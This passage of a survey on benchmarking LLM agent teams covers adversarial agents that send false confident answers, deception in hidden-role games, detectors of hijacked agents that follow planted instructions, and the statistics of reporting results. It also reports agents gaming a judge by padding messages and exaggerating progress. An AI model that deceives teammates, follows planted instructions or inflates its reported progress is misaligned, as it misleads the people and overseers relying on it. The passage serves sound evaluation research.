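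The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after six rounds in which every agent could write to every other. Most teams had four agents using a strong model, two using a weaker one and one adversary, which sent a weak model's answers with a confidence of 100%. The last row instead shows results for four strong agents and three adversaries.

| Questions | Strong agents, sender's confidence | Weak agents, sender's confidence | Strong agents, receiver's scores | Weak agents, receiver's scores |
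|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 math problems (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 81 → 50 | 23 → 49 | 81 → 78 | 26 → 34 |
| MATH-500 (Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-1.5B) | 68 → 47 | 44 → 47 | 68 → 72 | 42 → 55 |
| 30 common-sense questions (GPT-5, GPT-4o) | 85 → 17 | 72 → 17 | 83 → 82 | 77 → 80 |
| AIME 2025 (Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-4B) | 78 → 0 | 62 → 0 | 74 → 67 | 67 → 72 |
| HMMT-25 (GPT-5.6-sol) | 100 → 10 | – | 100 → 93 | – |

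The first row shows why strong and weak agents need separate scores. Under CP-WBFT, discussion more than doubled the weak agents' accuracy but lowered the strong agents' by 31 points. A single average would hide these opposite effects.

The most striking result is in the last row, where four agents that had every answer right were talked out of nine in ten of them. It is also the only row with a current model, and it has no weak agents that could explain part of the drop. Averages can mislead here too, because Lee and colleagues' overall accuracy includes the adversaries' wrong answers. A team whose four honest agents are always right scores only 57.1%, so a robustness score should cover only the honest agents.

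The comparison between the two methods is less fair than it looks, because false confidence attacks the exact signal that CP-WBFT relies on and the new method ignores. An adversary aimed at the new method would write wrong answers that look convincing to a receiver. Lee and colleagues tested only one kind of adversary, which they acknowledge as a limitation. They also report no runs without an adversary, so for most of the table we can't tell how much of the drop came from the lies and how much from the method itself.

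A team can appear to tolerate many liars because the attacks are weak. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reported that, in pilot tests on grade-school math, teams of seven tolerated up to six malicious agents. The classical bound for a team of that size is two, but it applies to agents that can't check what they hear. An agent that can solve the problem itself may ignore any number of wrong answers. A task that each agent could do alone is therefore a poor test of whether a team can withstand deception.

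### Games with hidden roles

In social deduction games such as Werewolf and Mafia, a few players secretly belong to a hostile group. They know one another, while the other players have to identify them through discussion and vote them out. *SocialGym* (2026) includes 22 games, six of them with hidden roles, and a program determines the winner of each.

These games are useful because players have a strong reason to lie and the result is clear. They can also be used to test a lie detector without labeling individual lies. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) proposes giving the detector to one of two equally skilled players. Without it, each should win half the games, so the detector helps if the player who has it wins more often than that.

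The main limitation is that a player's role is a poor label for whether their statements are lies, since werewolves make many true statements and villagers can be wrong. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* also points out that whether lying helps a player in Werewolf depends heavily on their role. A program that only learned to recognize werewolves could therefore appear to detect lies in the game but fail in any other setting.

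In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) tried to identify deception by privately asking each speaker whether its statement was deceptive. Werewolves said yes for 56 of 74 statements and villagers for 107 of 150, nearly the same share. Villagers apparently counted caution and omissions as deception, so these labels hardly separate liars from honest players. The Doctor, an honest role, attracted more suspicion than the werewolves. The paper's abstract and results give very different counts of statements, so all its figures are rough.

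A comparison with people has a similar problem. Kao and Vats (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, found that a detector identified the mafia less accurately in 35 games played by GPT-4o agents than in 28 human games. They take this as a sign that the agents deceived well. But copies of one model may all write alike, which would make any player harder to pick out.

Hidden-role games are therefore a reasonable way to compare models' skill at deceiving and at finding deceivers. But they are weak evidence about working teams, where most members are honest and nobody has been told that there is a liar.

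### Why most accusations can be wrong

Liars are usually a minority in a working team, so a detector's accusations are less reliable than its accuracy suggests. Suppose a detector catches 90% of liars and wrongly accuses 10% of honest agents. In 100 depot teams of eight agents, each with one liar, it accuses 90 of the 100 liars and 70 of the 700 honest agents, so only 56% of its 160 accusations are right.

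In general, the share of correct accusations, called precision, is

pT / (pT + (1 − p)F),

where p is the share of liars, T the share of liars caught and F the share of honest agents accused. If only one team in ten has a liar, p falls to 1 in 80 and precision to about 10%, although the detector hasn't changed.

False accusations are also common within each team. If the detector's errors are independent, the chance that it flags none of the seven honest agents is 0.9⁷, or 48%. A team that expels every agent the detector flags would therefore lose at least one honest member in more than half its runs.

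Abbasi and colleagues measured this effect in detectors of hijacked agents, which follow instructions an attacker has planted in the material they read. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen normal session, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When 2% of sessions were attacks, the detector's precision was only 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every attack it correctly flagged.

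Most test sets hide this because attacks are so common in them. In the evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of mixed test sets. If 44% of sessions were attacks, the same detector would have a precision of about 76% under the formula. A benchmark should therefore report T and F separately and calculate precision for several plausible shares of liars.

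The detector's precision also depends on which honest sessions the test includes, because some look much more suspicious than others. Changing only the mix of honest sessions moved precision between 3.9% and 11.7%.

### Too trusting and too suspicious

A test that contains only lies would give a perfect score to an agent that believes nobody, so the invented results below are for agents that receive seven true messages for every false one.

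| Agent | False messages rejected | True messages accepted | All messages judged correctly | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts everyone | 0% | 100% | 87.5% | 50% |
| Trusts nobody | 100% | 0% | 12.5% | 50% |
| Discerning | 80% | 90% | 88.75% | 85% |

Accuracy hardly distinguishes a gullible agent from a discerning one, because most messages are true. Averaging the rates at which an agent accepts true messages and rejects false ones does distinguish them, but a benchmark should still report both rates, since the two kinds of error have different consequences. Rejecting a true message may be harmless if another agent can repeat it, but may otherwise be fatal.

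Four Bridges shows how harmful excess suspicion can be. In the 79 runs with an honest informed agent, its warnings reached 237 other agents. Those that voiced doubts entered the dangerous room 44% of the time, compared with 21% for the rest. Doubt may not have caused all of this difference, since agents chose whether to doubt. Casey and colleagues checked one other explanation, that agents doubted the warning because an earlier plan had assigned them that room. Only 15 agents had that assignment, and they were less likely to express doubt.

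What agents know about each other strongly affects their trust. When Casey and colleagues told all four agents that one of them knew which room was dangerous, the share of honest runs in which someone entered it fell from 88% to 0.4%. Warning agents about liars can reduce trust. In a test by Berdoz and colleagues, agents that had read such a warning agreed less often, even though all of them were honest. Benchmarks should therefore state exactly what the prompt reveals about possible liars.

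The wording of an honest message also matters. In separate runs, Casey and colleagues used two methods to make an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, more honest. The other agents questioned 4% of the model's warnings under the method that produced longer ones, and 37% under the method that produced short ones. A low score for trust may therefore reflect how poorly the honest agents explained themselves.

The fairest test uses matched pairs of runs. In the depot task, three agents could hold copies of the same records, with one agent contradicting the other two. In half the runs the lone agent is lying, and in the other half it is honest and the other two have outdated copies. An agent that always sides with the majority will get half of these right. To do better, an agent has to examine the evidence, for example by asking when each copy was made.

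### What 44 security evaluations measured

In September 2026, Yang and colleagues audited 44 evaluations of security in language-model teams. Thirteen calculated an "attack success rate", but they did not all measure the same thing. Suppose a deceptive agent sends seven messages in each of 100 depot runs. The other agents believe 210 of the 700 messages, at least one agent changes its answer in 60 runs, and the team settles on the wrong depot in 20. The attack success rate is then 30%, 60% or 20%, depending on which of these outcomes counts as a success. Papers should state what they count as a success and whether the rate is per message or per run, because rates can't be compared without these details.

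Many evaluations also don't compare the team with a single agent, so they can't show whether working in a team makes agents more vulnerable. In 21 of the works, the attack could have been tested on a single agent, but only six of them did so. If a planted instruction fools both a single agent and a team 60% of the time, the team has neither caused the problem nor made it worse.

Membership was fixed in 42 of the 44 works, and the other two allowed only limited creation of new agents. These tests can't show what happens when a liar joins during a run, or when the team expels one and it returns under a new name. They also don't establish how a claim such as "withstands 25% liars" applies to a team whose size changes during the run.

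Yang and colleagues' wider review found that researchers evaluate recovery less directly than prevention and containment. Researchers can easily mistake containment for recovery. If the depot team expels agent 5 in round three, the lies stop, but the false figures are still in everyone's totals and the team will still name B. To test for recovery, a benchmark can expel the liar at a fixed round and let the run continue. In the earlier example, a team that removes all the effects of the lies should return to about 76%, the score of seven honest agents. If it stays near 60%, it has contained the liar but has not recovered.

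## Running the benchmark and reporting the results

A team can succeed in one run and fail in the next, even with the same stock figures, so chance affects every measure described so far. A report has to state how large that effect could be and give readers enough detail to check the result.

### The run as the unit of evidence

Suppose the eight depot agents complete 25 runs and agree on the right depot in 15 of them. The sample has 25 observations, not 200 (one per agent per run), because the agents in a run read each other's messages and tend to be right or wrong together.

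For a success rate p in n runs, the 95% Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

Over many repeated experiments, a 95% confidence interval contains the true rate about 95% of the time. For 15 successes in 25 runs, the interval is 41% to 77%. Counting each agent as a separate observation would turn this into 120 successes in 200 and give an interval of 53% to 67%, which is far too precise. With four times as many runs and 60 successes in 100, the interval is 50% to 69%, only about half as wide as with 25 runs.

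The formula also works when a team never succeeds. Berdoz and colleagues used it for their sets of 25 runs, and in some sets every run timed out. The interval for 0 successes in 25 runs is 0% to 13%, so a team with a true success rate of 10% could produce that result.

### More runs or more tasks

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate two sources of uncertainty. Results vary between runs of the same task, and some tasks are harder than others. With M tasks and N runs of each, the variance of the average success rate is

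(τ² + w/N) / M,

where τ² is the variance of the true success rate across tasks and w is the average variance of a single run within a task. More runs per task shrink only the second term.

In their example, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of tasks and 80% of the time on the rest. The variance in success rate between tasks is then τ² = 0.0675, and the average variance between runs of the same task is w = 0.16. With 200 runs in total, running 20 tasks ten times each gives a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, while running 200 tasks once each gives 3.4. Even unlimited runs of the same 20 tasks would leave a standard error of 5.8 points. These figures assume that the tasks are a random sample of the kind the researcher cares about.

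In the depot benchmark, each seed creates a new task, so 100 runs should normally use 100 seeds. Running some seeds more than once measures how much results vary on the same task, which is impossible with one run per task, as in Silo-Bench.

Scores can vary widely between runs of the same benchmark. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran single coding agents on the same 500 tasks ten times. An unchanged agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the model to its most predictable mode did not remove the variation. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. The last figure is the most relevant to someone who needs a dependable team.

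### Paired seeds and the number of runs

A comparison of two systems should use the same draws of stock figures for both. If System 1 succeeds in 60 of 100 runs and System 2 succeeds in 70 of 100 runs on different draws, the 95% interval for the difference is −3 to 23 percentage points, so System 2 may be no better.

If they worked on the same draws, a researcher can count the draws on which only one of them succeeded. Say this was System 1 on b = 5 draws and System 2 on c = 15. The interval is

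(c − b)/n ± 1.96√(b + c − (c − b)²/n) / n,

or 1 to 19 points, which is evidence that System 2 is better. Pairing helps only if the same draws tend to be hard for both systems. With b = 20 and c = 30, the interval would be −4 to 24 points, no narrower than without pairing.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) describes an alternative, the paired bootstrap, and uses it for differences in accuracy. The method also suits message load. A program draws a random sample of tasks from the results, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the difference. It does this thousands of times, and the spread of the values gives the interval.

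Before the first run, the researcher should decide which difference would matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between success rates p₁ and p₂ without pairing, each system needs about

7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / d²

runs.

| Success rates | Runs per system |
|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 80 |
| 60% and 70% | 350 |
| 60% and 65% | 1,470 |

Using paired draws reduces the number of runs needed from 350 to about 150 if exactly one of the two systems succeeds on 20% of draws. With 25 unpaired runs per system, only differences of roughly 30 points or more can be detected reliably.

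The researcher should also fix the number of runs and name one main measure in advance. Stopping as soon as a difference looks convincing produces too many false discoveries, and so does testing many measures. If a researcher compares two identical systems on 20 independent measures, there is a 64% chance that at least one measure will show a "significant" difference.

### One score or several

Many readers want a single number, but a weighted average depends on choices that have little to do with the systems. These invented depot teams have each completed 100 runs:

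| Team | Consensus accuracy | Deliveries per run | Load score (14/deliveries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 75% | 14 | 1.00 |
| Hub with a second check | 78% | 28 | 0.50 |
| One round of broadcasts | 90% | 56 | 0.25 |
| Five rounds of broadcasts | 88% | 280 | 0.05 |

If accuracy counts for 80% of the total score and load for 20%, the hub team beats one round of broadcasts by 0.80 to 0.77. If accuracy counts for 90%, broadcasting wins by 0.84 to 0.78. The order changes at an accuracy weight of about 83%, and no measurement can settle whether the weight should be above or below that.

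The scale used for load can also change which team ranks first. An alternative scale gives the lightest load in the comparison a score of 1 and the heaviest a score of 0. With only the hub and one-round teams, and with accuracy weighted at 80% and load at 20%, the hub team wins by 0.80 to 0.72. Adding the five-round team raises the one-round team's load score from 0 to 0.84, so the one-round team now beats the hub team by 0.89 to 0.80, even though neither team's performance has changed.

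A better summary is a profile, which lists each measure with its interval, or a frontier of accuracy against message load. A team is on the frontier if no other team is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Here, only the five-round team is off the frontier, because one round of broadcasts uses fewer deliveries and is no less accurate. Someone with a limit of 30 deliveries per run would choose the hub with a second check, although no weighting of accuracy and load score would rank it first. The frontier is also uncertain. The accuracy intervals for the two hub teams are 66–82% and 69–85%, so the second check may not improve accuracy.

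### Labeling the causes of failure

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces MAST, a list of 14 types of failure, such as repeating a step, ignoring another agent's input and stopping too early, and applies it to more than 1,600 records of multi-agent runs. The earlier figures for agents that stop too soon or too late come from this study.

Three people labeled a sample of the records and reached a kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

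κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance-corrected agreement is 0 when judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) gives an example of why raw agreement is not enough. A model and a person each judged whether simulated users had behaved properly in the same 100 runs.

| | Model: pass | Model: fail | Total |
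|---|---|---|---|
| Person: pass | 73 | 17 | 90 |
| Person: fail | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The person and the model agreed on 77 of the 100 runs, but the model missed six of the ten failures. The person passed 90% of runs and the model passed 79%, so they would agree 0.90 × 0.79 + 0.10 × 0.21 = 73% of the time by chance, and kappa is only 0.14. A model that passed every run would have agreed with the person 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.

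MAST's agreement score of 0.88 comes from only 15 records, which the annotators labeled in rounds, discussing their disagreements between rounds. It shows that people who worked out the definitions together can apply them consistently, but a newcomer might agree with them less.

OpenAI's o1 then labeled most of the records without human review. When the researchers compared it with human labels, it was 94% accurate, with a kappa of 0.77, but it found only 77% of the failures that people had marked. Most of the 14 types are absent from any one record, which makes high accuracy easy to achieve. If a judge catches a share T of real cases and wrongly flags a share F of the others, the corrected frequency of a failure is

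(flagged share − F) / (T − F).

With T = 0.77, F = 0.03 and 20% of runs flagged, the corrected figure is 23%.

Later checks of such judges have had mixed results. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model label conversations between pairs of agents and compared its labels with those of four experts. On one label, the model agreed with the experts' majority at a kappa of 0.71, while the experts agreed with each other at only 0.40. The model could predict the majority view, but the label was probably unclear.

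*MAESTRO* (2026) gave three more judge models the same answers and definitions, and they still disagreed about the detailed causes of failure. They received only the team's final response and the correct answer, so they could not detect, for example, that a run had never ended properly.

A label may also describe something that happens in successful runs. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), the MAST label "incorrect verification" applied to 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini-3-Flash. With GPT-OSS-120B, it applied to 94% of failed runs and 50% of successful ones. Researchers should therefore label a sample of successful runs as well as the failures, to see how strongly each label is associated with failure.

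The MAST list of failure types may not fit every team. It includes lost conversation history, restarted conversations and repeated steps, but *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* reports that these do not arise when each agent keeps its own private context. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends starting from the records of the system under test. For the depot task, a program can find missing figures and wrong sums in the log, so a model needs to judge only what depends on the wording of messages.

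### Blaming a particular agent

Researchers may want to know which agent caused a failure so they can repair the team. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a set of 184 failures labeled with the responsible agent and step. The paper defines the decisive error as the earliest one whose correction would turn the failure into a success.

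The table shows how often models identified the agent and step that the annotators had chosen. The three studies used different sets of logs, so only rows from the same study are directly comparable.

| Study and method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best results | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, full logs | 65.9% | 30.3% |
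| Chen and colleagues, full logs and replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5, short logs | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5, long logs | 82.1% | 35.7% |

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, showed that developers may be unable to assign blame reliably when the log omits what each agent read. The Who&When logs contain only what the agents wrote, and they estimate that developers cannot reliably assign blame in at least 21% of those cases as a result.

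*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models are better at finding the step that caused a failure. But all its percentages for long logs are multiples of 1/28, so the test apparently included only 28 long logs. If so, Opus 5 found the right step in 10 of them (35.7%, with a Wilson interval of 21% to 54%), and the older Opus 4.8 found it in 11 (39.3%).

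Which agent is to blame for a failure also depends on how blame is defined. Suppose agent 5 reports a wrong figure and agent 8, whose job is to check the figures, misses it. Agent 5 is to blame under the Who&When rule, but Chen and colleagues would blame agent 8, because the team could still have recovered until the check failed.

Experts disagree about which steps contributed to a failure, even under one definition. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to mark every such step. All three marked the same step in only 16.2% of cases, and 56.1% of the marked steps were marked by just one expert. Some of this disagreement may arise because more thorough experts marked steps that the others did not. Still, a judge that disagrees with a single official label may be making a reasonable choice.

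A more practical test is to correct the suspected step, rerun the steps after it and see whether the team succeeds. *ReplayRCA* (2026) scores a diagnosis this way, without using a model as a judge. This helps identify corrections that work, but the corrected step may not be the original cause of the failure.

Replays need a control, because a failed run may succeed the second time without any repair. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) describes a method that accepts a repair if it works in two of three replays. If unchanged replays succeed 40% of the time, a useless repair would pass that test with probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ ≈ 35%. *Repairs for Whom?* instead counts only the gain over unchanged replays. The same control exposed the useless fix in MAMUBench.

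### Are three dimensions enough?

In an audit from May 2026, Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, proposes four dimensions for evaluating teams:

- Task success.
- Parallelism efficiency, such as the time one agent needs divided by the time the team needs.
- Collaboration quality, such as how much messages repeat each other.
- Protocol overhead, such as the share of tokens spent on coordination, or how far one bad message spreads.

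Under Zhang's rule, a benchmark is truly multi-agent if it reports at least three of the four measures. Most of the benchmarks in the audit report only task success, and no open benchmark reports all four. The audit covers a curated selection of 84 works, 18 of them benchmarks. These counts do not describe the whole field, since the selection is curated and omits benchmarks such as AgentsNet and Silo-Bench.

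Zhang gives no argument for the threshold of three metrics, which can accept benchmarks that don't measure coordination and reject ones that do. For example, a benchmark could meet it by reporting success, parallelism and overhead. Eight agents that answer separately and then vote never coordinate, but they would do well on all three metrics because they work at the same time and exchange no messages.

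The consensus test by Berdoz and colleagues would fail because it measures neither parallelism nor token cost, even though it tests agreement directly. Parallelism is also a poor measure for the depot task. One agent with all 32 figures can answer at once, while a team has to exchange messages first, so even a perfect team would look inefficient.

Zhang later recommends reporting all four dimensions, which is more informative, but a researcher would still need the no-communication baseline to show that the agents' messages made a difference. The choice of dimensions should depend on the claim. To support a claim that a team coordinates well, a researcher should report task success, a direct measure of the interaction and that baseline. Parallelism matters only if the claim is about speed.

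### Changing models, leaked tasks and tuned prompts

A company can update a hosted model without changing the model's name. If a researcher tests System 1 in March and System 2 in June, an update between the tests could explain the difference in results. Alternating the two systems over the same days avoids this problem. Repeating a few fixed draws at the start and end of the experiment can also reveal a large change in the model.

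A model may have seen the test tasks during training. New seeds stop it from memorizing the stock figures, but it could still have learned from published transcripts that the agents should share the figures and add them up. The researcher can check for this by asking which depot is emptiest or by changing the form of the records. A large drop in accuracy would suggest that the agents had learned how to do this particular task rather than how to coordinate.

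Prompts and the surrounding software can favor one model. Bjarnason and colleagues tested two coding models in two harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools:

| Model | Nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 34.9% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% | 34.4% |

Devstral-2 is twice as good as DeepSWE-preview in one harness, and the two models are tied in the other. This may be partly because DeepSWE-preview was trained in R2E-Gym. Researchers running a benchmark should test models with at least two prompts or harnesses, put the same effort into tuning each model, and use different seeds for tuning and for the final results.

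Scores also lose their meaning when developers train agents on them. Zhang describes lead agents that send more messages when a judge rewards each message, and others that copy a helper's summary into the main record to exaggerate progress. A depot team that earned points for every useful delivery could split one message into four, with one figure in each. Keeping some tests, such as the planted errors described earlier, out of training makes this easier to detect.

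### A reporting checklist

A correct number can still mislead readers who don't know how the researchers defined it, as with attack success rates. Missing numbers matter too. In *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 7*, Meiklejohn (2026) checks whether a paper reports failure rates as well as success rates, and assumes that a system's token cost is high if the paper doesn't give it.

The checklist below covers the 100 depot runs from the section on consensus accuracy. The remaining details are invented, and the ranges are 95% intervals.

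| Item | Depot example |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | Discussion beats a vote on the opening answers |
| Task | Eight agents, four depots, ten rounds, everyone can write to everyone |
| Runs | 100 runs, seeds 1–100, number fixed in advance, none excluded |
| Model and software | Exact versions, settings and dates; all prompts and logs published |
| Tuning | Two prompts tried on seeds 1001–1050, better one used |
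| Drift check | 20 draws repeated at the end, 2 results changed |
| Main result | Consensus accuracy 55% (45–64%), counting all runs |
| Main comparison | Opening vote 60%; paired difference −5 points (−16 to 6) |
| Agreement | 70% (60–78%); three runs agreed on a depot nobody had proposed |
| Solo baseline | 98% (93–99%) |
| No-communication baseline | 2% (1–7%) |
| Fixed rules | Always name A: 25%; share and add all figures: 100% |
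| Convergence | Half of runs by round 4; 30 runs unfinished at round 10 |
| Message load | 84 deliveries per run, six times the minimum; 1,900 tokens written, 14,000 read |
| Silent agent | Agent 5 stops after round one: 48% (38–58%) |
| Deceptive agent | Agent 5 lies to half the team: 31% (23–41%); seven honest agents without its data: 50% (40–60%) |
| Causes of the 45 failures | Figures missing 26, wrong sum 13, other 6; figures also missing in 8 of 55 successes |
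| Labeling method | Program for figures and sums; two people read the other 6 |
| Conclusion | Messages are necessary for agreement, but there is no evidence that discussion beats the opening vote |
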